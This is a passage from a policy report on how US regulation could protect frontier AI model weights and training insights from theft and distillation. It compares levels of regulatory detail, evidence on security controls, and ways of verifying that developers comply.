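A rival that stole all of the techniques could in principle train an equally good model on 10,000 chips instead of 80,000. In practice, it would probably get only some of them and would need people who could apply them. Even so, the theft could undo much of the effect of American chip export controls.

The RAND researchers identified 44 ways to steal such insights, compared with 38 for weights. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence methods and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A hidden recorder like the one in the OpenAI case could not capture terabytes of weights, but it might capture one of these insights.

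The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know the whole of a valuable technique. At the lower levels this is ordinary good practice. At the top two, companies would need isolated facilities shielded against leaking signals, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. RAND expected these measures to disrupt work more than the equivalent protection for weights, because they restrict what employees may tell one another. A regulator might reasonably require two people to approve any copying of weights, but a rule about what colleagues may discuss would be much harder to enforce or justify.

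A standard for protecting weights would still help a little to protect the insights behind them. Stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, and RAND treats adequate protection for the weights as a foundation for protecting the insights. An insider-threat programme could cover both the weights and the insights.

### Imitation through a model's outputs

Distillation imitates a model's abilities without access to its weights. A rival opens accounts with the developer, often under false names, and sends many questions chosen to bring out the abilities it wants. It then removes the bad answers and trains its own model to produce responses similar to the rest. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had acted against one such effort. Trump's June memorandum also directed agencies to help companies counter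 the practice.

The limits on outgoing data that protect weights do almost nothing to stop a rival from collecting a model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about six gigabytes of text, compared with two terabytes for the model in the earlier example. At one megabit per second, copying the weights would take about six months, while copying the answers would take around 13 hours. A cap tight enough to prevent this would also leave the developer unable to sell its service.

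The useful defences against copying a model through its outputs are in the service that customers use. A developer can verify customers' identities, limit how many questions each account can ask, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Each measure burdens honest customers, who may also ask many similar questions. A federal standard could include such measures, but they belong in a separate part from the rules on storing weights securely and logging access to them.

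Distillation gives an imitator less than stealing the weights would. The imitator needs a capable model to start from and has to pay for the training, which transfers only the abilities that show up in the answers collected from the original model. If the original reliably refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, those explanations will not be in the data. Someone with the stolen weights could try to remove the refusals and use all of the model's abilities. A federal baseline for protecting weights is therefore more valuable for preventing dangerous misuse than for preserving a commercial lead.

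### RAND's comparison of four approaches

Mitch and colleagues rated their four ways of governing frontier AI security on how much security each would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how little it would burden the industry. On the last criterion, "high" means a light burden.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Spares industry a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a federal regulator | High | High | Low |
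| Authorisation of developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, not a count of thefts prevented at AI companies.

The ratings for security and compliance are the same in every row. This makes sense, because a rule provides no security at a company that ignores it, but it means the two columns should not count as independent points in favour of regulation. Much of the difference between the approaches is in how many developers each would cover and how hard each would be to refuse.

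The table also makes self-regulation look worse than certification, since it scores lower on security and compliance and the same on burden. But certified companies would have to pay for audits and follow common rules, while under self-regulation each company could do as it liked, so the burdens are not really equal.

The "high" rating for a federal regulator assumes that it can set requirements that would stop foreign states from stealing model weights. The researchers thought this approach had the greatest potential to do so, but developers cannot meet requirements that depend on technology that does not yet exist.

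It also assumes that the regulator is well run. In the other industries the researchers studied, companies complied less and had more security gaps wherever leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement was weak.

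## How detailed the requirements should be

Even a regulator with full powers over frontier developers would have to decide how detailed its requirements should be. It could order a company to prevent theft of its model weights by any method that works, or it could specify the security equipment to use. The choice affects how much compliance costs, how quickly the rules go out of date, and whether anyone can prove that a company has broken them.

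### One requirement in three forms

Consider a rule that limits who can copy a model's weights. These three versions are invented:

- **Outcome.** No employee acting alone, and no intruder using one employee's account, can copy the weights.
- **Risk-informed.** The developer must assess how much harm a thief could do with each model and restrict copying in proportion. If a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, no employee acting alone can copy its weights.
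- **Named control.** Two authorised employees must approve every copy of the weights, each using a hardware security key, and the storage system must keep a record of both approvals for two years.

Suppose the rule applies to a company where 200 researchers can read the files.

Under the outcome version, the company has to find every route by which one person could take the weights, including ones not usually thought of as copying, such as saving a backup during a training run. It could then close those routes with better software, a second approval or a cap on outgoing data, and switch to cheaper methods as they become available. An assessor would borrow an ordinary researcher's account and try to get the weights out. Success would prove that the company had broken the rule, but failure would show only that the assessor's methods did not work in the time available.

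Under the risk-informed version, the company tests its models before it decides how to guard them. It might let all 200 researchers copy a small model that summarises documents, while tightly restricting access to its best one. The assessor has to judge the tests as well as the security, because a company that underestimated a model's knowledge of biology could follow its plan perfectly and still leave a dangerous model's weights poorly protected.

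A named control, such as requiring two approvals to copy the weights, is much easier to check. The company changes the settings on its storage system and hands out keys. The assessor picks 50 copies at random from the system's records, checks that each has two approvals, and tries to make a copy with only one approval. Another assessor would probably reach the same conclusion.

But that verdict may not mean much. If the same two managers have to approve 300 copies in an eight-hour day, they have about a minute and a half for each and will probably start approving everything. A researcher might also extract the weights through a series of operations that are each permitted. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and warn that current AI chips' security features do not prevent it.

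A rule can name a security control and still be vague. One of RAND's lists of controls includes encrypting weights and restricting access to "authorized personnel only". A company could meet the access requirement by authorising its entire staff. The two-person rule is easier to enforce because it specifies the number of people, the action and the record required.

### Where the proposals fall

The table orders the proposals from least to most detailed, regardless of whether they would be binding. The last row lists proposals that leave the requirements for someone to write later.

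| Degree of detail | Proposals | What a developer would have to do about weights |
|---|---|---|
| No set level of security | The 2024 reporting rule; the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill; voluntary partnerships with agencies; Nevo's programme | Report on its security, submit to tests or accept help |
| General duty | The 2023 company pledges; Matheny's security guarantees; the senators' duty of care; the New York and Illinois laws | Take precautions that are "appropriate", "reasonable" or similarly undefined |
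| Developer's own plan | California's SB 53; the July version of the FRONTIER Act | Write a framework and follow it |
| Goals with suggested practices | Both drafts of NIST AI 800-1; the Cyber AI Profile | Pursue the goals by the suggested means or others |
| Requirements graded by risk | The hazard levels of November 2026; the Pentagon's framework for contractors; the regulator and the federal authorisation scheme designed by Mitch and colleagues | Meet stricter requirements as the danger or sensitivity rises |
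| Named safeguards | The 2023 international guidelines; the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*; SP 800-218A; the reported terms of the 2026 review framework | Use particular safeguards, mostly without exact settings |
| Long lists of controls | RAND's five security levels; industry certification | Put a whole set of controls in place |
| Controls with technical specifications | The storage conditions in the AI diffusion rule; the SL5 standard | Meet figures and specifications that an assessor can measure |
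| Not yet written | The Romney bill; the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts; the licensing plans of 2023 and 2024; Cantwell's principles; Biden's order on federal sites; the Action Plan's data-centre standards; the baseline in the June 2026 memorandum; the NSA playbook; NIST's overlay for developers | Wait for the details |

The most detailed documents have the least force. The SL5 standard is voluntary, and the government never enforced the diffusion rule. Most of the bills that would bind developers leave the details to an agency. If one passed, the agency's staff would have to decide how specific the rules should be, with far less public attention than a debate in Congress would get.

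### What rules in other industries required

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in the security rules of other American industries. They said their sample had seven regimes, but their overview lists eight.

| Regime | Security requirements | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| National Industrial Security Program, for contractors with classified information | Detailed prescribed procedures | Small firms found the rules a barrier to government work |
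| Defence contract clause on sensitive information (DFARS 7012) | Set cybersecurity standards | Audits in 2019 found firms without basics such as multifactor authentication |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Detailed controls, with alternatives allowed | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure businesses received certificates |
| FedRAMP, for cloud services that agencies use | Controls in three tiers of impact | Delays led some agencies to use unauthorised services |
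| Electricity grid standards (NERC CIP) | Ten mandatory standards | The standards left out some recognised best practices |
| Health records law (HIPAA) | A mix of prescribed rules, outcomes and risk assessment | Small providers struggled to assess their risks, and audits found widespread gaps |
| Chemical plant standards (CFATS) | 18 outcomes, for high-risk sites only | Officials left the cybersecurity guidance unchanged for over a decade |
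| Nuclear plant regulation | Safeguards required as a condition of a licence | No failure described |

The rules for protecting government information tended to be the most prescriptive, because officials wanted contractors to handle it as agencies do. Detailed rules also suited the payment card industry, where banks and shops hold the same kind of data on similar systems. Chemical sites vary much more. The researchers gave the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. Requiring a perimeter fence there would make little sense, but controlling access to the building would serve the same purpose.

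Frontier developers fall somewhere between these cases. They all hold the same kind of asset, a very large file that researchers need to use, and this favours common rules. But one may train on its own chips in its own buildings while another rents from a cloud provider, so a rule about who guards the server room would affect them very differently.

Although outcomes are supposed to age better than named controls, a regulator that sets them still has to keep up with technology, because companies need to know what it will accept. In the chemical programme, "secure your computer systems" was still a sensible aim after ten years, but the guidance on how to achieve it had become outdated, and some companies no longer found it relevant.

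Several of the other failures had little to do with how detailed the requirements were. Defence contractors had clear instructions but did not follow them, and nobody checked until later.

The study doesn't show which type of requirement works best. It rests on case studies, published literature and interviews conducted between January and March 2025, relatively few of them with current employees of AI companies. Some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. The researchers did not measure breach rates under the different regimes, and said too little public data existed to draw firm conclusions about which produced the best security. They also warned that some features of these regimes resulted from political bargains rather than deliberate design.

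### Whether detailed controls reduce breaches

Some of the better evidence that a short list of basic controls helps comes from Israel. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a compulsory government survey from 2020 and 2021, using responses from 993 firms that knew about official cybersecurity directives issued in 2017.

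In the raw data, firms with more controls reported more incidents. This doesn't show that the controls caused the incidents, because attractive targets buy more protection and many firms improve their security only after an attack. To get around this problem, the researchers compared firms that said they had fully implemented the directives with firms that had not. They treated full implementation as a sign that a firm had been vigilant before the year in which the survey counted incidents.

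For large, high-revenue firms that used cloud services and sold online, adopting six basic controls reduced the estimated chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%. The controls were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and avoiding software that its maker no longer supports.

The estimated effect is large but imprecise. The standard error is about 22 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The survey counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that a firm had to deal with. The method assumes that vigilance reduces incidents only through the listed controls, but a vigilant firm may also set up its systems more carefully. The researchers drew no conclusions about any single control.

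Woods and Seymour (2024) were more sceptical of mandates in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*. They reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that linked security measures to real incidents or losses. Reducing the number of exposed systems and installing updates quickly had the best results. Both are matters of degree and depend on continuous work by skilled staff.

Multifactor authentication shows the problem with requiring only that a company have a given control. In a Microsoft study, it made individual accounts 99% less likely to be taken over by an attacker. Yet when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organisations, multifactor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. This may be because companies introduce it inconsistently, leaving some accounts without it, or because Marsh's clients face more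 capable attackers. Woods and Seymour concluded that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control, and that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk.

This conclusion goes further than their evidence. Most of the studies found correlations, and few looked at controls inside a company's network, because researchers can scan a company's public servers but not its internal permissions. Both authors also have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer that produced some of the data. If implementation matters most, a regulator could write better rules, for example by requiring two approvals on every route to the weights and testing for gaps.

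Privileged access management, which means restricting and monitoring the most powerful accounts, is the closest measure to the copying rule for which there are results. It had the second-largest association with fewer claims in Marsh's study, but IBM ranked the broader category of identity and access management only twelfth among the factors that reduced the cost of a breach. Neither study tested two-person approval for copying a file.

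The evidence on complete standards is weaker still. eWeek's *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* reported a survey that the security vendor Imperva used to argue for the payment card standard. The comparison between compliant and non-compliant companies doesn't show that compliance helped, because careful companies may be more likely both to comply and to avoid breaches. In addition, 88% of the survey's respondents did not agree that compliance had a positive effect on the number of breaches.

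Little of this transfers directly to a handful of developers facing foreign intelligence services. The studies mostly cover ordinary firms, and most of their attackers were probably criminals who move on when a target proves difficult. A state that wants one particular file will keep trying. In a study of Google accounts that Woods and Seymour reviewed, authentication using a person's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. If each targeted attempt has a 24% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of getting in at least once:

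1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The studies support requiring basic controls, because a developer without them would be vulnerable to any attacker. They provide almost no evidence on what would stop a state from stealing weights. Better data may never arrive, because with so few frontier developers and no reliable count of thefts, researchers could not measure whether a new rule had reduced theft.

### Certainty and change

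When a standard names specific controls, companies can budget for them before they build anything. A common list of controls also helps customers compare developers. One security manager whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed found the prescriptive rules for classified information easier to follow because they left little room for interpretation.

But it is hard to write good detailed rules for methods that are still experimental. The researchers compared 126 measures from RAND's security levels 2 to 4 with five existing standards and guides, including NIST's SP 800-53 and the payment card rules. Several measures had no explicit standard, among them monitoring how people and programs interact with weights, confidential computing, and having testers try to steal the weights. A regulator that fixed the details now might lock developers into a poor design. The researchers recommended running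 pilot projects and issuing interim guidelines before setting formal standards.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, supervise closely how developers follow them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They assumed that safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at designing their own. They wrote that a more rule-based approach may be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

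The assumptions fit some parts of weight security much better than others. Nobody has long experience of running a frontier model inside tamper-resistant hardware, so a principle makes sense for that. But restricting file permissions and recording who opens a file are decades-old practices. Schuett and colleagues accepted that governments could write some requirements as rules from the start, and limiting who can copy weights is a good candidate for such a rule.

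Critics of detailed rules also worry about box-ticking. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may assume they are secure once they have completed the required steps. Flexible rules have a similar weakness, because a company can write an impressive security plan and not follow it. They also take more work to supervise, since someone has to read each plan and judge whether it is adequate. That is a serious obstacle under the health records law, which covers more than a million organisations. There are so few frontier developers that reviewing their plans would be much easier, provided the regulator can hire people who understand them.

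### Proving that a state cannot steal a file

Mitch and colleagues' sample outcome for their proposed regulator was to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, removing or tampering with weights. This is the right aim, but a company could never show it had achieved it.

Suppose testers make 20 independent attempts to steal the weights, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, this would still happen about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Each attempt would also have to be as good as a leading state's top-priority operation, which no testing budget is likely to cover.

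The regulator would also have trouble proving a violation. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the company could argue that no defence would have stopped it. If nobody detected a theft, the company would appear to have complied.

A regulator can make a required outcome testable by specifying the attacker and the result. For example, it could require that a team of ten, with three months and one researcher's account, be unable to remove more than 1% of the weights. A real team could attempt this, and the company could still choose its own defences. The data limit in the 2025 export rule was checkable in a similar way. Passing the test would not prove that the company was safe from a larger operation, and the regulator should not claim that it did.

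Meeting detailed requirements doesn't prove that a company's weights are safe from theft either. For links between sites, the SL5 standard requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, each validated to a set federal level. An assessor could confirm this in an afternoon. But Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether long-distance links can be secured against nation-states at all, even with several such devices.

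### Overlays, tiers, review dates and classified annexes

Overlays let a regulator add detail by building on existing guidance. NIST's planned overlay for AI developers would map the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and the draft AI 800-1.

Progress has been slow. On its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST listed five planned overlays in October 2026, but only the one for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) had an outline. In that outline, circulated in January, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the controls for moderate-impact systems. This may be reasonable for a company forecasting sales, but an overlay for frontier weights should start from the high-impact controls, as the export rule did. NIST has also said that organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions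 as they like, so an agency that wanted a firm baseline would have to decide which controls were compulsory.

With tiers, a regulator can apply different kinds of rules to different models. In Mitch and colleagues' design, every registered developer would meet a prescribed baseline, and those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations would also have to achieve specified security outcomes against state attackers. Developers could experiment with how to achieve those outcomes, because defenses against state attackers are less well understood than the baseline measures.

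However, the baseline looks too demanding. The researchers proposed controls roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, even for models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, whose developers would certify their own compliance. A start-up with a small, harmless model might have to run an insider-threat programme and sweep for hidden microphones. A lighter baseline for the bottom tier would fix this.

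Fixed review dates can keep detailed rules current, provided that missing one does not cancel the rules. When the law behind the chemical plant standards expired in 2023, CISA lost its power to enforce them. It would be safer to keep old requirements in force until new ones replace them, and to put technical details in an annex that the agency could revise more often than the main rule. NIST is testing a faster way to write AI standards by publishing very early "zero drafts" for comment. Mitch and colleagues warned that an agency moving quickly might settle on a method before anyone knows which works best.

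Some details should not be public. A rule that described which foreign techniques a developer had to withstand would show foreign intelligence services what American agencies knew about those techniques. The government could publish the requirement and put the techniques in a classified annex, but many of the engineers building the defences would not be able to read it. Google already handles classified information, while newer companies may lack the cleared staff and secure rooms to do so.

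Mitch and colleagues suggested that agencies share intelligence through "tearlines", unclassified summaries that pass on a warning without revealing how the government learned of it. Tearlines would also work here. For instance, an annex might describe how a foreign unit compromises a particular maintenance tool, while agencies use the tearline to tell developers to remove that tool from any machine that stores weights.

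## Who would check that developers comply

Companies can honestly misjudge their own security. Mitch and colleagues concluded from other industries that even well-intentioned organisations may fall short without independent checks. A federal baseline would therefore need someone to examine developers, and the proposals disagree on who should do it.

### Four ways to check the same company

Suppose a federal rule requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, and a company follows the rule on its main storage system. But six months ago, during a training run, an engineer saved a backup to an old server. Nobody on the security team knows about the backup, and any of a dozen colleagues can still download it.

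With self-attestation, the company compares its security with the rule, gathers documents such as access policies and network diagrams, and has an executive sign a statement that it complies. An agency may read the documents. This is cheap and can reveal a missing policy or a plan that obviously wouldn't work. The signature also makes it easier to punish a company that knowingly lies. But self-attestation would not reveal the old server, because the executive wouldn't know about it and would sign in good faith.

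A third-party assessor is usually a firm that the developer hires from an approved list, and the two agree on which systems to examine. The assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, checks a sample of settings and records, and reports any failures to the body that grants approval. This would catch a company whose practice differed from its written rules, but it would find an old server that still held a copy of the weights only if that server was among the agreed systems or the assessor searched for stray copies.

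Mitch and colleagues designed a regulator whose inspectors would visit buildings, question security staff, researchers and executives, walk through the training process, and compare what they saw with the company's security plan. Employees could report violations to them in confidence, so an engineer might tell them about a server the company had left out of its plan. But inspectors would have to understand AI development well enough to notice such omissions themselves.

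In a government penetration test, officials and the company first agree on limits, such as not interrupting service to customers. The testers start with realistic access, perhaps one employee's account, and look for any route to the weights. They report what worked, the company makes repairs, and the testers try again. Because they search the network itself, they have the best chance of finding an old server missing from the company's list. They could try to extract a dummy file of the same size to avoid putting the real weights at risk. A test provides little information about routes nobody tried, and its results start to go out of date as soon as the company changes its network.

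Regulators often combine these methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, uses reports from power plants to decide where to send its inspectors. In Mitch and colleagues' design, only developers of the largest models would face the full set of checks, while those in the middle tier would have yearly audits.

### The verifier in each proposal

| Who would check | Proposals | What they would check |
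|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the developer | The 2023 company pledges; NIST's drafts, profile and overlays; the guidance from CISA and the NSA; RAND's security levels; the SL5 standard | Whatever the developer chooses, though RAND advises hiring outside testers |
| Officials who read reports or ask for proof | The 2024 reporting rule; the senators' duty of care | The developer's account of its own precautions |
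| Third-party assessors | The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts; the AI diffusion rule; Google's proposal; the federal authorisation and industry certification schemes of Mitch and colleagues | Security controls or wider risk management, depending on the proposal |
| Government staff inside or visiting the company | The SAFE AI Act; the November 2026 framework; Mitch and colleagues' regulator | Models, safeguards and, in the last two, protection against theft |
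| Government penetration testers | Nevo's programme; Mitch and colleagues' regulator; voluntary partnerships, if the company agrees | Whether skilled attackers can get in |
| Government model testers | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill; Trump's June 2026 order | What a model can do, not how the developer stores it |
| A new regulator, by methods still to be chosen | The Romney bill; the licensing plans of 2023 and 2024 | Compliance with its standards or licences |
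| Not specified | Matheny's security guarantees; Cantwell's principles; Biden's order on federal sites; the Pentagon's framework for contractors; the Action Plan's data-centre standards; the NSA playbook | Left for later |

Several of these checks could miss poor security around the weights. A company might pass every test of its model's behaviour while keeping the model on an insecure server. A law that relies on evaluators or assessors should explicitly require them to examine storage and access. The conformity tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 could give them a common method, if the agencies publish it.

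### Defence contractors

The Pentagon's experience is the most useful precedent because it tried self-attestation, began moving to outside certification, and then suspended that change. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have to follow NIST's SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. For years the Pentagon largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied.

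For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), the Department of Defense's inspector general selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or did not involve controlled unclassified information, or because the information was kept on government systems. They found deficiencies at the other nine, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities, and access that people did not need for their work.

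The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 12,075 had similar problems. But the failures were in basic controls, which a company ought to be able to check for itself.

The Pentagon's offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information, so they could not have checked the right companies. At one contractor, classified information that had spilled onto a commercial cloud and a webmail server stayed there for almost two years. An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by keeping an accurate register of developers that hold dangerous models.

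A rule issued in September 2020 required contracting officers to verify that contractors had implemented SP 800-171. The DoD Office of Inspector General pointed out in its *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* that the rule applied only to contracts awarded or extended after 30 November that year, so officers did not have to check contractors with earlier contracts until those contracts came up for renewal.

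Companies also seem to overrate themselves. A person quoted in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* described contractors reporting high scores that government assessors then lowered by 100 or 150 points. A perfect score is 110, and each missing requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so scores can be negative. This is one person's account, not an average, but it fits what the auditors found.

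The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme, CMMC, requires some defence companies to have their compliance checked by outside assessors. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reported that the Pentagon expected about 35% of defence companies to need an outside assessment every three years, and only 2% to be allowed to assess themselves for the same level. The outside assessments were due to begin on 10 November 2026, with government-led audits for the most sensitive contracts a year later.

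There were far too few assessors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026) put the number of companies that would need one at roughly 80,000. Experts told Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, that about 100 assessors existed and that the Pentagon needed thousands. Spread evenly over three years, the work would come to:

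80,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 100 ≈ 267 assessments a year for each assessor

That is more than one every working day. The contractors weren't ready either. In a 2025 survey that Infosecurity Magazine cited, only 1% of them felt fully prepared.

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, suspended the requirement on 13 July 2026. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and said that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Companies must still assess themselves, and the government leads assessments of selected companies. According to Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told officials to remove the outside and government assessments from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity.

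Certification could cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment, or $388,600 if the firm could assess itself, according to Small Business Administration figures reported by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If the two estimates describe similar firms, about two-thirds of the cost is unrelated to the outside assessor, and a firm that honestly meets the requirements would have to pay that part either way.

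The Pentagon then asked companies for their views, including on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", as quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy. It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of the respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so also has an interest in the outcome, argued that nothing can replace third-party verification and that self-attestation had already failed. The 2019 audit supports the second claim.

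Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a better criticism, that CMMC relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. A company that passes in January can be insecure by March. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term changes.

None of this is evidence that self-attestation works. The Pentagon suspended outside assessments because of what they cost small suppliers, and that reason hardly applies to frontier developers. Even a $593,800 assessment would cost less than 1% of the $78 million reportedly spent to train GPT-4, although checking a frontier developer against something like SL3 would cost more. A dozen or so developers also wouldn't overwhelm the assessors. But the suspension makes CMMC much less useful for checking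 compliance with the security framework that Congress ordered for the Pentagon's AI contractors.

### Cloud services

FedRAMP has relied on paid assessors for much longer. Officials decide whether to authorise a cloud service after an accredited assessor has tested it.

In January 2024 Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that agencies' and providers' estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Authorisation could take a year or more. Mitch and colleagues attributed the delays to the programme's difficulty keeping up with the growing number of applicants. Accrediting more assessors would not necessarily have helped, because officials still had to review the results.

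A frontier developer might train and replace a model in the time a FedRAMP authorisation takes. If it had to wait for approval before training, a backlog at the agency could make it lose its lead. If it could train while it waited, the agency might not examine its defences until after the months when the weights were most valuable. A regulator could avoid both problems by approving a company's facilities instead of each model, and by granting temporary approval to a company that had passed a basic inspection.

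### Nuclear plants and chemical sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and can suspend or revoke a plant's licence. It also stages mock attacks in which a trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach and disable equipment whose loss could release radiation, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Since 2005, the law has required a mock attack at each plant at least every three years.

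In the mock attacks of the 1990s, the attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, even though all the plants had security plans that met the commission's rules. However, plant staff know the date in advance, for safety reasons, so guards can prepare as they couldn't for a real attack. A penetration test of an AI developer could be more realistic, because testers can attack a computer network without warning the staff who defend it, as long as a few executives know.

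At chemical sites, inspections stopped when CISA's authority expired on 28 July 2023. CISA had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month across some 3,200 high-risk sites, and more than a third of them had found at least one security gap. At that rate, a year without inspections would leave more than 600 visits' worth of gaps undiscovered:

160 × 12 ÷ 3 = 640

Some companies would have found and fixed these security gaps themselves, and CISA continued to offer voluntary help. Nobody knows how many did, because the inspectors who used to count the gaps no longer had the right to enter the sites. Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that a few years without one would not show that inspections were unnecessary.

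### Which agency could do the work

An agency inspecting AI developers needs the legal power to enter their premises, staff who understand their systems, and security clearances for anyone who has to know how foreign intelligence services operate. No federal body has all three.

NIST knows the most about standards but has no inspectors. Its AI center has always been small, and Congress gave it no more than $10 million in 2024. Under Mitch and colleagues' plan, the center would become the regulator, with its own director of security and compliance and a five-member board to oversee major decisions. This would keep the people who write the standard close to the people who check compliance. But companies have so far worked with the center voluntarily. It would have to learn to punish them, and some might become less open with it.

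CISA has inspected private companies before, in the chemical programme, and Mitch and colleagues noted that it already runs free penetration tests for companies that want them. But its work with AI developers is advisory, and the agency had lost about a third of its roughly 3,400 staff by the end of 2025.

The NSA probably has the best testers, and its staff hold the necessary clearances. It offers free threat intelligence and penetration testing to defence contractors, so a developer with a Pentagon contract might already qualify for help. But its legal authority covers national security systems, so it would need a new law to test a commercial developer's network without the developer's consent. Many people would also object to giving an intelligence agency permanent access to companies that hold millions of customers' conversations.

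The Bureau of Industry and Security can audit companies that hold export licences, but only for compliance with export rules. The Pentagon team that assesses defence contractors, which reportedly found scores 100 points too high, gets its powers from the contracts.

The most practical arrangement would probably be for a civilian regulator with legal powers to borrow testers from the NSA. The regulator would decide whom to test and what to do about the results, and the testers could access only the customer data that the test required.

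The number of people needed is modest. Eight permanent inspectors at each company would total 120 even if a rule covered 15 companies, the upper estimate for the 2024 reporting rule. By comparison, the health department at one point had 60 investigators to enforce health privacy rules at more than a million organisations, or one for every 17,000. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% from 2010 to 2023, while complaints and breaches rose.

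Hiring the right 120 people would be harder than paying for them, because frontier developers pay security engineers much more than the government does. Congress could exempt the regulator from normal pay rules, as the Romney bill would have done for some staff. It could also charge developers fees to fund the regulator, which is how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget.

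### When the developer pays the assessor

Most third-party schemes have a conflict of interest, because an assessor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client to a more lenient assessor. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so a single client could provide a large part of an assessor's income.

Accreditation reduces this risk only if someone checks the assessors properly. Auditors who examined how the Pentagon's programme approved its assessors found that two had not signed the required agreements and code of conduct. The programme had approved another four without confirming that their quality-control leads had the right certificates (Mondaq, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*). These paperwork failures suggest that the vetting was careless, though they do not prove that any assessor passed an insecure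 company.

Mock attacks can have the same problem. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers for the exercises. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so at those sites its employees were testing their colleagues.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence on how to reduce the conflict. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

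Smokestack readings are easier to repeat than a security assessment. The experiment also tested several changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But an AI regulator could copy all of the changes by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning the assessors itself, and sending government testers to recheck a few companies each year. None of this would make the assessments much more expensive.

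Another option is to use assessors that companies don't pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed this for a different task, assessing which models are "covered frontier models" under Trump's June order. The order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and the paper objected that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessment while agencies keep the final decision. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they have no need to please a developer.

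The paper was about testing what models can do, but these centres would also suit checks on weight security because they already have secure buildings and cybersecurity staff. But they depend on government money, so they might hesitate to report that the agency funding them had been too lenient.

### Files that would help a thief

An audit file could help a thief as much as a penetration test report could. It would be most useful to a thief before the company had fixed the failures it listed. Mitch and colleagues suggested giving companies up to 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days to fix moderate ones.

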